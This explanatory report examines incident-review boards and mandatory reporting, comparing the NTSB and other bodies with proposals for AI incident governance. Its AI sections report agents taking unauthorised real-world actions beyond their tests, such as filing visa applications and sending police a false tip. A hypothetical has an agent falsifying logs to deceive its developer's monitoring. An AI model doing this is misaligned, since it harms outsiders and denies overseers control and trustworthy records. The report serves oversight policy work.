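# Post-incident review boards and mandatory reporting for serious AI incidents

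## What is a post-incident review, and which AI events call for one?

A post-incident review is an inquiry into an accident or dangerous failure. It aims to establish what happened and why, and to propose changes that would prevent a recurrence. In aviation, rail and shipping, many countries give this work to a review board that is separate from the operator and publishes the causes it finds and its recommendations.

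US officials began to build reporting channels for AI incidents in October 2026, after a run of cases in which AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) acted outside the limits of their tests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of such incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. These are one vendor's figures, and the co-founder thinks the real number is probably above 80.

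### The stages of a review

A full review has nine stages. An event occurs, and the operator's monitoring systems, an employee or an affected outsider detects it. The operator then sends a notification, a short first report of the incident, usually within a fixed number of hours or days. The operator also preserves the evidence. Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, look for causes and publish their findings. Based on these findings, they make safety recommendations, each a formal proposal to a named body for preventing a recurrence. That body responds in writing, and where the law imposes a response duty, it must either accept the recommendation or give reasons for refusing it. Later, a legislature or regulator receives a follow-up report on what has changed.

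Notification differs from the looser exchange of safety information that goes on all the time. Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserve "incident reporting" for a formal notification to a designated government body, and use "information sharing" for the continuous traffic among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.)

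Companies' internal procedures stop earlier in the cycle. In NIST's (2026) workshop programme, an Amazon Web Services speaker summarised the traditional framework for security teams as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The last phase is for the organisation's own benefit, and no outside body has to respond in writing to the lessons.

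Detection is already a weak point for AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for a machine-learning workshop in July, cites an analysis of cloud services running generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident later because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, a problem that participants in the NIST workshop raised, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

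Post-incident reviews depend on what the developer kept. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the list of things to preserve includes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), intermediate checkpoints, the test environment, network logs and actions that the controls rejected. An agent's own account of what it did needs checking like any other claim. The agencies also want humans to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them.

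### Databases, audits, enforcement and post-mortems

An incident database collects many events so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, draws on news reports. A database's curators choose its entries but work mostly from what others have made public, so an entry can seldom explain a failure that the developer has not explained. Counts are also hard to interpret. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, observes that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Regulators can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven, but most other uses of AI have no comparable measure of use.

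An audit does not require an incident. The auditor checks whether an organisation's controls meet a standard, and the organisation commonly hires the auditor and agrees the scope. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices recommend using independent external auditors to assess control, monitoring and detection arrangements.

In an enforcement action, a public authority tries to establish that someone broke the law and to impose a penalty. SB 53, California's 2025 act on the most powerful AI models, lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties. Such a case may end with a fine and leave the technical cause unexplained, while a post-incident review can find serious causes even when nobody broke the law.

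The company's own post-mortem is the closest relative of a review, and people most easily mistake it for one. Engineers who know the system write it, which is a real advantage, but the company decides how widely to look and what to publish. Legal advice can narrow it further. The lawyers writing for National Law Review suggest that companies run investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve privilege, the rule that shields certain communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. What reaches the public is often thin. Manifold Security, a vendor that keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, found that companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them and the exact model and version in 12%, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

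A legal duty to report incidents does not by itself produce a post-incident review. Section 22757.13 of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports that developers file and, from 2027, to send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The section does not provide for an investigation of causes or for recommendations to the developer.

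### Three official thresholds

No government can investigate every odd output, so each regime sets a threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "critical safety incident" for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act uses "serious incident", in Article 3(49). The October practices use "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order directed US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". California and the EU attach legal duties to their terms, while the agencies' practices are voluntary.

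| Term | What has to happen | What has to result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident: stolen weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights | "death or bodily injury" |
| Critical safety incident: loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "death or bodily injury" |
| Critical safety incident: catastrophe | "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm |
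| Critical safety incident: deception | The model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | No harm, but "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Serious incident | "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment |
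| Control incident | "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures | Nothing further |
| Control near miss | An event that did not become a control incident | A "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one |

The EU definition depends entirely on consequences, which may be indirect. For example, the article *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, describes a person acting on a faulty output and causing serious damage. Unlike the other consequences, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations requires no physical damage.

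California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also depends mostly on harm. Under the weights clause, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or the model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. The act's definitions don't include "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose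 AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Only the deception clause in California's law covers events that have not yet caused harm. It applies only if the developer concludes that the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its RAISE Act; an earlier version had tied safety incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

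The October definition of a control incident is based on what the AI system does. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised payments. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an adversary directed the agent to do. If an attacker plants text that the agent reads and obeys (prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. The TechRadar writer objects that this leaves a blind spot for the affected organisations, which suffer the same intrusion whatever its cause.

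In general safety usage, a "near miss" is an event that caused no serious harm but plausibly could have. The agencies' "control near miss" is further removed from harm, because it is an event that nearly became a control incident, and a control incident itself need not have harmed anyone.

### One invented case

Suppose that a developer tests an agent on a practice copy of a building-permit application. The practice page fails to load. The agent finds the permit office's real website, completes the form there and submits it. A clerk notices that the application makes no sense and discards it. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. (Hoefer describes a close real counterpart, in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department.)

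This is not a critical safety incident in California, because there was no injury or catastrophe and the agent did not deceive its developer. False entries on the form would not change that, since the clause covers deception of the developer, not of the clerk. The answer is less certain if the agent also falsified its logs to hide the submission, because that would be deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, which a form-filling test was not designed to elicit. Someone could still argue that a stray permit application shows nothing about a risk to 50 lives, though others could reply that a model able to conceal its actions has shown a capacity for evading control, which the act lists among the routes to catastrophe. The developer judges this first, because it decides whether to file a report.

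On the facts given, the event is also not a serious incident in the EU. If the agent had put a real person's details on the form, a lawyer might argue that this infringed data-protection obligations and therefore fundamental rights. But Article 73 of the AI Act places the reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems on the EU market, and it may well not cover an agent that is still being tested.

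The case is probably a control incident under the October definition, because nobody told the agent to use the live site and the restriction to the practice copy was at least an implicit limit on its task. The remaining doubt is whether one discarded form is "significant". If it isn't, the event is still a strong candidate for a control near miss.

The harm-based definitions thus make the outcome depend on the clerk. Had the clerk approved the application, the agent's conduct and the failure in the developer's controls would have been the same. This is the main argument for reviewing such events, and there is some evidence that harm-based thresholds miss many of them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 test runs and found no resulting harm, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts. A threshold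 of death, injury or serious damage would have caught none of them. (The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figures are no guide to how often commercial products fail.)

Conduct-based thresholds require the developer to do part of the investigation before it knows which kind of incident it has. An outside observer can see an injury, but only someone with the logs can tell whether the agent acted uninstructed or obeyed an attacker's hidden text. These thresholds may also cover many trivial boundary crossings, so developers should probably record near misses briefly in a common format and keep full reviews for the significant ones. The *Eurasia Review* article proposes that each record include the assignment, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects.

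Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. They also say the field has yet to settle what separates an incident from a near miss, and when a single incident begins and ends. Counting the 20 visa applications as one incident or as 20, for example, would change any statistic that included them. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) read the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 as assuming that one system fails on one occasion. That assumption doesn't fit Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms pushed prices up by reacting to one another and no single algorithm caused the increase.

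The research agenda treats differences among taxonomies, the schemes that sort incidents by cause or type of harm, as less of a problem. Several can coexist in one database because they serve different purposes. Sidhu and colleagues think governments must eventually reconcile their definitions, because definitions determine legal obligations. They see the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap, and offer monitoring guidelines and a reporting template to help fill it.

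### The three clocks

Every incident has three dates: when it occurred, when someone detected it and when the developer notified an authority or the people affected. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The newsletter post *Profitable Panic* dates the notice to the police to 7 October, nine days after the discovery.

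Legal deadlines generally cover only the second interval. California allows a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and the EU's maximum periods run from the day the provider becomes aware of a serious incident. The false tip met neither definition, but a developer with the same timeline and a 15-day limit would have met the deadline with six days to spare, even though it reported 81 days after the event.

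A deadline that runs from discovery also gives developers an incentive not to look for incidents. Suppose two companies have the same reportable event on 1 March. One has good monitors, finds the event the next day and must report it by 17 March. The other finds it on 1 June and has until 16 June. Both obey the law, but the company that invested in monitoring faces the regulator and the bad publicity three months sooner. Over the years it will also file more reports, while a company that never looks for incidents may never have to file any.

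If the reporting deadline ran from the event itself, a developer could be in breach before it knew that anything had happened, and a developer that discovered an incident late would have a reason to hide it. Starting the deadline at discovery is defensible if the law deals with detection separately. SB 53 does so in part by requiring large developers to publish how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". EU law lets a provider file an incomplete first report and supplement it later, which speeds up notification but does not improve detection.

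Recording when an incident happened, when it was discovered and when it was reported would be an easy improvement. In Manifold Security's ledger, the median time from an agent's first action to the company's public disclosure is 70 days, but this figure does not separate slow monitoring from slow reporting. SB 53 has the same weakness because it requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery.

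## How does an accident investigation board work?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and issues safety recommendations. It covers every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees in September 2025 and must be ready to respond to more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year.

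### The trigger and the evidence

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States. On railways, it must investigate accidents that involve a death, substantial property damage or a passenger train. The board can also investigate any transport accident that it judges catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. Fixed criteria make it hard for an operator or a politician to keep an embarrassing accident out of review.

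The NTSB's staff can barely handle its caseload. In 2025 the board adopted 1,436 reports but sent investigators out on only 242 domestic cases, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An appendix of about 20 pages lists investigations that the board did not complete, most of them into railway accidents.

Even before investigators arrive, an aircraft operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all records of the flight and the aircraft's maintenance. Until the board takes custody, people may move the wreckage only to rescue someone, to protect the public or to prevent further damage. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memos about the accident until the board permits otherwise. The October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies include a comparable list for AI developers, but following it is voluntary.

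Investigators may enter the accident site, copy records from any date, take wreckage and question anyone who knows something relevant. If a company refuses, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel on major hacks, never had this power. The maximum civil penalty was only $1,850 in the 2022 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, so the pressure on a company comes mainly from the courts and from the board's control of the investigation.

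Unless the authorities suspect a crime, the NTSB's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, and the board alone decides when and how to test the evidence. It controls testing because a test can alter or destroy the part being examined. Everyone else with a legitimate interest must wait for access. A company may use what it learns during the investigation to fix a hazard, but it must tell the lead investigator before making the change.

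### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 staff, too few to include an expert on every engine, radio and altimeter, so it designates outside organisations as "parties" to an investigation, and they lend it their specialists. An organisation qualifies only if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply technical staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, is automatically a party in aviation cases, as the NTSB's *The Party System* explains. Nobody else has a right to take part, and a company the board leaves out cannot appeal.

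A company with party status learns the facts early and accepts several conditions in return. It must promptly hand over whatever it obtains during the investigation, and it may not publish any of it without permission. It must also disclose to the board the findings of any internal review of the accident. Its representative should, where practicable, have had no direct involvement in the accident, and cannot be a lawyer or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. A party that withholds information can lose its status.

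Parties take part directly only in the fact-finding. They may later submit proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, but NTSB staff analyse the facts independently and the board alone determines the probable cause. This is the main safeguard against a company judging its own product. It doesn't protect the fact-finding stage, when party specialists help decide which facts the staff receive.

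### From first facts to a vote

The board usually publishes a preliminary report about a month after a major accident. The report sets out the known facts without naming a cause, so that other operators can check for the same hazard while the investigation continues. But early facts are incomplete, and the public may settle on an explanation that the later analysis contradicts.

The board sometimes then holds a public hearing, where witnesses testify under oath. The parties attend, but Code of Federal Regulations section 845.6 bars them from being represented by lawyers. A hearing puts testimony on the public record and lets outsiders see how the organisations explain themselves, but it also takes investigators' time away from the analysis.

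Staff then draft findings, a probable cause and recommendations, and the members vote on them in a public meeting. A finding is a single conclusion about the accident, and it may rule a factor in or out. The probable cause is the board's formal statement of why the accident happened, and it can name several causes. The public vote makes identifiable people responsible for the conclusions. It also lets the members, who are political appointees, change what the technical staff wrote.

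### Separation from the regulator and from the courts

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it independent of the department in 1974. The department also contains the FAA, whose decisions can contribute to an accident, and an investigator under the same leadership would have found it awkward to say so. The separation is incomplete in practice, because the FAA is a party to every aviation investigation and the lead investigator can designate an FAA employee to exercise an NTSB investigator's authority.

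The drawback of this separation is that the board cannot order anyone to do anything, including by regulating equipment or operations or starting enforcement action. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, wrote in a statement attached to a 2026 accident report that its recommendations are "simply words on a page" unless someone acts on them, because they are voluntary.

A second separation keeps the board out of lawsuits over compensation. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of a board's accident report may be used as evidence in "a civil action for damages" arising from a matter in the report. The usual argument for this rule is that companies would cooperate less and dispute every sentence if the board's conclusions could help defeat them at trial. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets a related limit on testimony by NTSB staff. The reasons it gives include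 keeping the board impartial and not spending public money on private litigation.

Under this rule, a bereaved family may have a public report that explains exactly what went wrong and still have to hire experts to prove it again in court. They can use the factual reports that investigators compile along the way, because the rule bars only the report with the board's conclusions. The text mentions only civil actions for damages, so it doesn't bar the report from a criminal prosecution or a regulator's penalty case. Cockpit recordings have a separate and stricter rule. A court must first examine the material privately and decide that a party could not get a fair trial without it, and it must then keep the recording under seal.

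The board also avoids assigning blame. Its investigations have no opposing sides and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Homendy says human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", so an investigator who finds a mistake should ask what made it possible. Someone who wants a named person held responsible has to look to the courts or the regulator.

### The collision near Washington, January 2025

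On the night of 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. PSA Airlines was flying the jet for American Airlines, and the helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight.

The NTSB had authority to investigate, with the military participating, because one aircraft was civil and the other military. It would not have had authority over a crash involving only army aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists 13 parties, including the FAA, the army, PSA Airlines, the helicopter's manufacturer Sikorsky, and the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions.

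| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Collision at about 8:48 pm; the NTSB receives notification at about 9 pm |
| 30 January 2025 | The investigation team deploys |
| 11 March 2025 | Preliminary report and two urgent recommendations to the FAA |
| 30 July to 1 August 2025 | Public hearing |
| 27 January 2026 | The members vote on the findings, probable cause and recommendations |
| 12 February 2026 | Homendy testifies to Congress and supplies the full analysis |
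| 17 February 2026 | Publication of the final report |

The board can make urgent recommendations before it issues a final report. Five weeks into the investigation, it asked the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever two particular runways were in use, and three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts.

Each of the three main organisations held a different part of the evidence:

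- The army's evidence included the helicopter's voice and data recorder, its altimeters and transponder, maintenance and training records, and interviews with other army pilots.
- From the FAA the board had tower recordings, interviews with controllers, aircraft position data going back to 2018 and the history of the helicopter routes.
- PSA Airlines' side of the record covered the jet's recorders, its pilots' training, and the company's instructions for approaching the airport and responding to collision warnings.

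The board needed both the tower's and the helicopter's recordings to work out what the helicopter crew had heard. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew that the jet was circling to runway 33. The tower's recording contains the word "circling", but the helicopter's recorder did not pick it up because of poor reception. With about 20 seconds left, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet. At that moment, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. An investigator who had only the tower's recording might have concluded that the crew ignored two clear messages.

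Investigators also learned things from interviews that recordings could not show. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) recounts that the controller, who was handling helicopters and airliners at the same time, told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. Traffic records support his account, showing a peak of 10 aircraft at about that time. The number rose to 12 in the last 90 seconds before the accident.

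Some of the evidence was perishable, and a right of access is of little use if nobody collects such evidence in time. The Department of Transportation's time limits for testing staff after an accident are two hours for alcohol and four for drugs. The board found deficiencies in the FAA's procedures and recommended that a supervisor on site decide on the tests without waiting for approval from elsewhere.

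In the first 15 of its 74 findings, the board mostly ruled out causes such as mechanical failure, fatigue, the weather and a shortage of controllers. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and had not acted on earlier recommendations. The board also blamed heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. Further causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the controllers' workload, and the army's failure to tell its pilots how far off their altimeters could be, which left the helicopter above the route's maximum altitude.

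Staff had proposed 48 recommendations, KTVZ reported, and the board members approved 50. Of these, 33 went to the FAA, eight to the army, and the rest to a military aviation policy board, the Department of Transportation, its inspector general and a technical standards body. Congress then took up legislation to put the recommendations into effect, and the NTSB welcomed the revised version in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026).

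The board voted two days before the anniversary of the collision, which was faster than usual. J. Todd Inman, the member who went to the scene, wrote of an "expedited timeline" that staff were ordered to meet, and the board's annual report has a separate appendix for investigations that run past 12 months. The public docket was also unusually large, at more than 19,000 pages.

### Can a party with a stake be trusted?

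The objection to the party system is that the organisations with the most to lose help to gather the facts. An airline or manufacturer may face hundreds of millions of dollars in claims. Excluding its lawyers helps, but its engineers also have a reason to protect their employer. Without lying, an engineer can leave a test unmentioned or steer colleagues towards another company's component, and NTSB staff may not know enough to notice. Victims' families cannot be parties, because a party must supply technical expertise and cannot send anyone who represents claimants.

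The best-known study of this worry is the RAND Corporation's *Safety in the Skies*, which the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s. It found an inherent conflict of interest, since the organizations most likely to be parties to an investigation are also the most likely to be sued over the accident. RAND recommended that the board bring in more independent experts from universities, laboratories and other government agencies, but did not advise abolishing the system.

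The defence is that only the parties understand the equipment. When a transponder fails to transmit, the people who know its settings work for the firm that made it or the unit that installed it. Waiting for outsiders to learn the system would delay the answer, and possibly the warning to other operators. Each party also faces rivals in the investigation. In the Washington case, the controllers' union and the pilots' union each had good reason to challenge an account that blamed its own members.

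The Washington report is some evidence for this defence. The FAA and the army were both parties, and both appear in the probable cause. But the report is weak evidence about private companies, because none of its 50 recommendations went to the airline or to a manufacturer. The investigation of a Boeing 737 that lost a door plug in January 2024 is a better test. Boeing was a party, and the NTSB still found that four critical bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The board also cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation after the company discussed unpublished details with reporters.

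These cases show that a party can lose, but not how often a party succeeds in keeping something out, since a successful omission leaves no trace in the report. Neither side has a comparison of similar accidents investigated with and without parties, so the strongest evidence on both sides is a few cases and an argument about incentives.

The defence would be weaker for AI in one respect. An air accident usually involves an airline, several manufacturers, unions and a regulator, each with its own records and reasons to contradict the others. When an AI agent leaves its test environment, a single developer may have built the model, run the test and stored the logs. A board that copied the party system would have the developer's expertise but no other parties to dispute the developer's account, unless the board recruited independent specialists or included the organisations that the agent affected.

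### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board, is closer to an AI review board in another way, because it investigates accidents inside privately owned plants, where the company controls the site and most of the evidence. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it began work in 1998. It investigates accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, and operators must report such releases to it within eight hours.

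The Chemical Safety Board's legal powers resemble the NTSB's. It can enter a plant, inspect records and issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine or regulate anyone, and its conclusions are also inadmissible in damages suits. It has no formal party system, so it relies more on its own investigators and on contractors. A company can still slow an investigation by resisting subpoenas. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the drilling contractor Transocean refused to comply with the board's subpoenas and argued that the accident was outside its authority. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2014.

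The larger difference is capacity. The Chemical Safety Board has had a few dozen employees and about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of the $145 million the NTSB requested for its regular work in 2027. It can therefore investigate only a small share of the releases operators report. In 2022 it had more than a dozen unfinished investigations, some several years old, and needed more than a year to clear them.

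Its survival is also less secure. The White House proposed closing the board in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, as it had several times during President Trump's first term. Congress decides the appropriation, and it kept the board open each of those earlier times.

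## How do a board's findings become reports that someone must answer?

People call a board's recommendations "binding" in three senses. The recipient may have to answer in writing, report its progress later, or carry the recommendation out. Suppose a board asks a railway to fit alarms to 400 trains. If the railway only has to answer, it can reply that alarms cost too much, give its figures and do nothing more. If it also has to report progress, it must tell a regulator or legislature each year how many trains have alarms, even if none do. It has to fit the alarms only if somebody with power over it makes the recommendation compulsory.

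Most boards can obtain an answer and perhaps a progress report, but only a regulator, a legislature or the recipient's own superiors can compel action. A board that gave orders would base them on close study of one accident, without having to weigh the cost of a remedy against other uses of the agency's money. It would also eventually have to investigate an accident that one of its own orders had contributed to.

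### The duty to answer

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to send the NTSB a formal written response to each recommendation it submits to the secretary. The response must indicate whether the secretary intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. The secretary must propose a timetable for anything to be adopted and give detailed reasons for anything refused. The board must then publish each recommendation and response in a free online database.

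The secretary may refuse any recommendation, and the section sets no standard for the reasons. Any pressure comes from publicity, because if a similar accident happens later, families, journalists and members of Congress can look up who rejected the recommendation and why.

The duty falls only on the secretary of transportation, whose department includes the FAA. The FAA received most of the recommendations after the Washington collision, but the section does not cover the army, an airline or a manufacturer. European aviation law is broader. Under Article 18 of EU Regulation 996/2010, anyone who receives a recommendation from accident investigators has 90 days to describe what they are doing about it or explain why they are doing nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to tell the recipient whether they consider the reply adequate.

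Coroners in England and Wales, who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths, can demand a reply from almost anyone. If an investigation reveals a continuing risk of other deaths, and the coroner believes that somebody should act on it, the coroner must send a report to whoever appears to have the power to do so. Regulation 28 of the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013 governs these reports. Regulation 29 requires the recipient, whether a private company, a hospital or a ministry, to reply within 56 days unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must set out the action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes none.

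Technology companies have received such reports. In October 2022, after the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a coroner in north London wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, Twitter and a government department. Molly was 14, and her social media feeds had contained large amounts of material about self-harm. One of the coroner's concerns was that the platforms did not separate children's content from adults'. The companies had until 8 December to reply, but they did not have to change their products.

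The coroners' system has weak follow-up. The regulations set no penalty for failing to reply, and the coroner has no power to check whether a promised change took place. Coroners normally raise a concern and leave the remedy to the recipient, who can then easily answer in general terms. Since 2025 the Chief Coroner has published the names of organisations that did not respond, which does at least some harm to their reputation.

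### How the NTSB classifies responses

The NTSB gives every recommendation a status that shows whether it is open or closed and what the board thinks of the response. "Open—Acceptable Response" means that the recipient has a satisfactory plan but has not finished carrying it out. "Open—Unacceptable Response" means that the board is dissatisfied with the response but is still pursuing the recommendation.

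The board closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient does what the board asked, does something else that the board considers good enough, or does more than the board asked. It closes a recommendation as unacceptable if the recipient's action falls short or the recipient never responds. The board also has closed categories for recommendations that newer ones have replaced or that no longer apply.

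After a report, much of the work is persuading recipients to act. In 2025 the board's staff reviewed 132 responses, held about 60 meetings with recipients and made 138 follow-up calls and emails, according to the NTSB's annual report. Staff have a reason to keep asking while a disputed recommendation stays open. Closing it as unacceptable ends those discussions, but the board must then explain its decision to Congress if the recipient was the Coast Guard or part of the Department of Transportation.

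### The duty to report progress

The secretary must also send Congress and the NTSB an annual follow-up report under section 1135(d). It covers only recommendations about airline operations under part 121, the FAA's rules for scheduled airlines. The secretary must list the recommendations that the department intends to adopt but has not completed, and those that it refused in the preceding year. For each unfinished recommendation, the secretary must describe the planned steps, propose a completion date, and explain any missed date in the timetable the department gave the board. This makes it harder for the department to accept a recommendation within 90 days and then fail to act on it.

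Section 1135(e), which Congress repealed in May 2024, required a wider annual report on the status of regulation. In one such report, the Department of Transportation (DOT) spent almost 80 pages on its response to the NTSB's Most Wanted List, a set of advocacy priorities that covered road, rail, air, water and pipelines. In a letter to a House committee chairman, DOT (2019) cited a separate 2004 act that required its pipeline regulator to report each year on outstanding recommendations from the NTSB and the department's inspector general.

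A 2003 act required the secretary of transportation to report on the status of open recommendations about 15-passenger vans, railway crossings and the medical certification of commercial drivers, and to update the report every two years. If a report was 30 days late, the NTSB had to notify one committee in each house of Congress. The provision expired after a few years, but a new review board could copy it with very little effort.

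California's annual summary of AI incidents contains no specific recommendations for a follow-up report to track. Legislators could compare one year's incidents with the next, but they would have no list of promised changes to check.

### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The commission traced the accident to a failed seal in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket and to a flawed decision to launch. On 6 June it published nine recommendations on subjects including the joint, the shuttle's management, the safety organisation and the number of flights.

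The commission had no authority over NASA, the US space agency, but urged it to report to the president on its progress after a year. On 13 June 1986, President Reagan wrote to NASA's administrator that the agency should implement the recommendations as soon as possible. He gave NASA 30 days to report how and when it would do so, including milestones he could use to measure progress. NASA delivered that plan in July and a fuller report on implementation in June 1987. The shuttle flew again in September 1988.

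NASA therefore had to answer the commission's findings, report and act, but only because it worked for President Reagan, who had the authority to require it. A privately held AI developer has no comparable superior outside the company, so a commission that investigated one would need a statute or a regulator to compel the company to respond.

NASA's two sorts of change had different results. Engineers redesigned the booster joint while an independent panel from the National Research Council oversaw the work, and they could test the new joint by firing full-size motors. NASA also created a new safety office at its headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the investigation board found that this office had not met the commission's intent. Its head had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, and those staff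 still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

NASA could truthfully report in 1987 that it had set up the office. The recipient of a recommendation writes its own progress report, and recording that a new unit exists is easier than showing that it can stop a launch. Someone independent needs to test such changes later.

### How the collision recommendations became two bills

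The main dispute in Congress after the Washington collision was over a technology called ADS-B. Aircraft in most busy US airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The FAA does not require ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and shows pilots nearby traffic. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In wherever it requires ADS-B Out, and that the Pentagon fit it to all military aircraft that use the national airspace, with an audible alert for pilots in both cases. In a simulation by the NTSB (2026), such a system would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

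Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in July 2025, before the final report came out, with Senator Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. The bill required ADS-B on civil and military aircraft and closed a loophole that let the military fly some aircraft without it. It also tightened oversight of helicopter routes near airports and required quarterly reports on compliance. The Senate passed it unanimously in December.

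The Pentagon endorsed the bill that month but withdrew its support shortly before the House voted in February 2026, citing costs and risks to operational security. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports a vote of 264 to 133, one short of the required majority.

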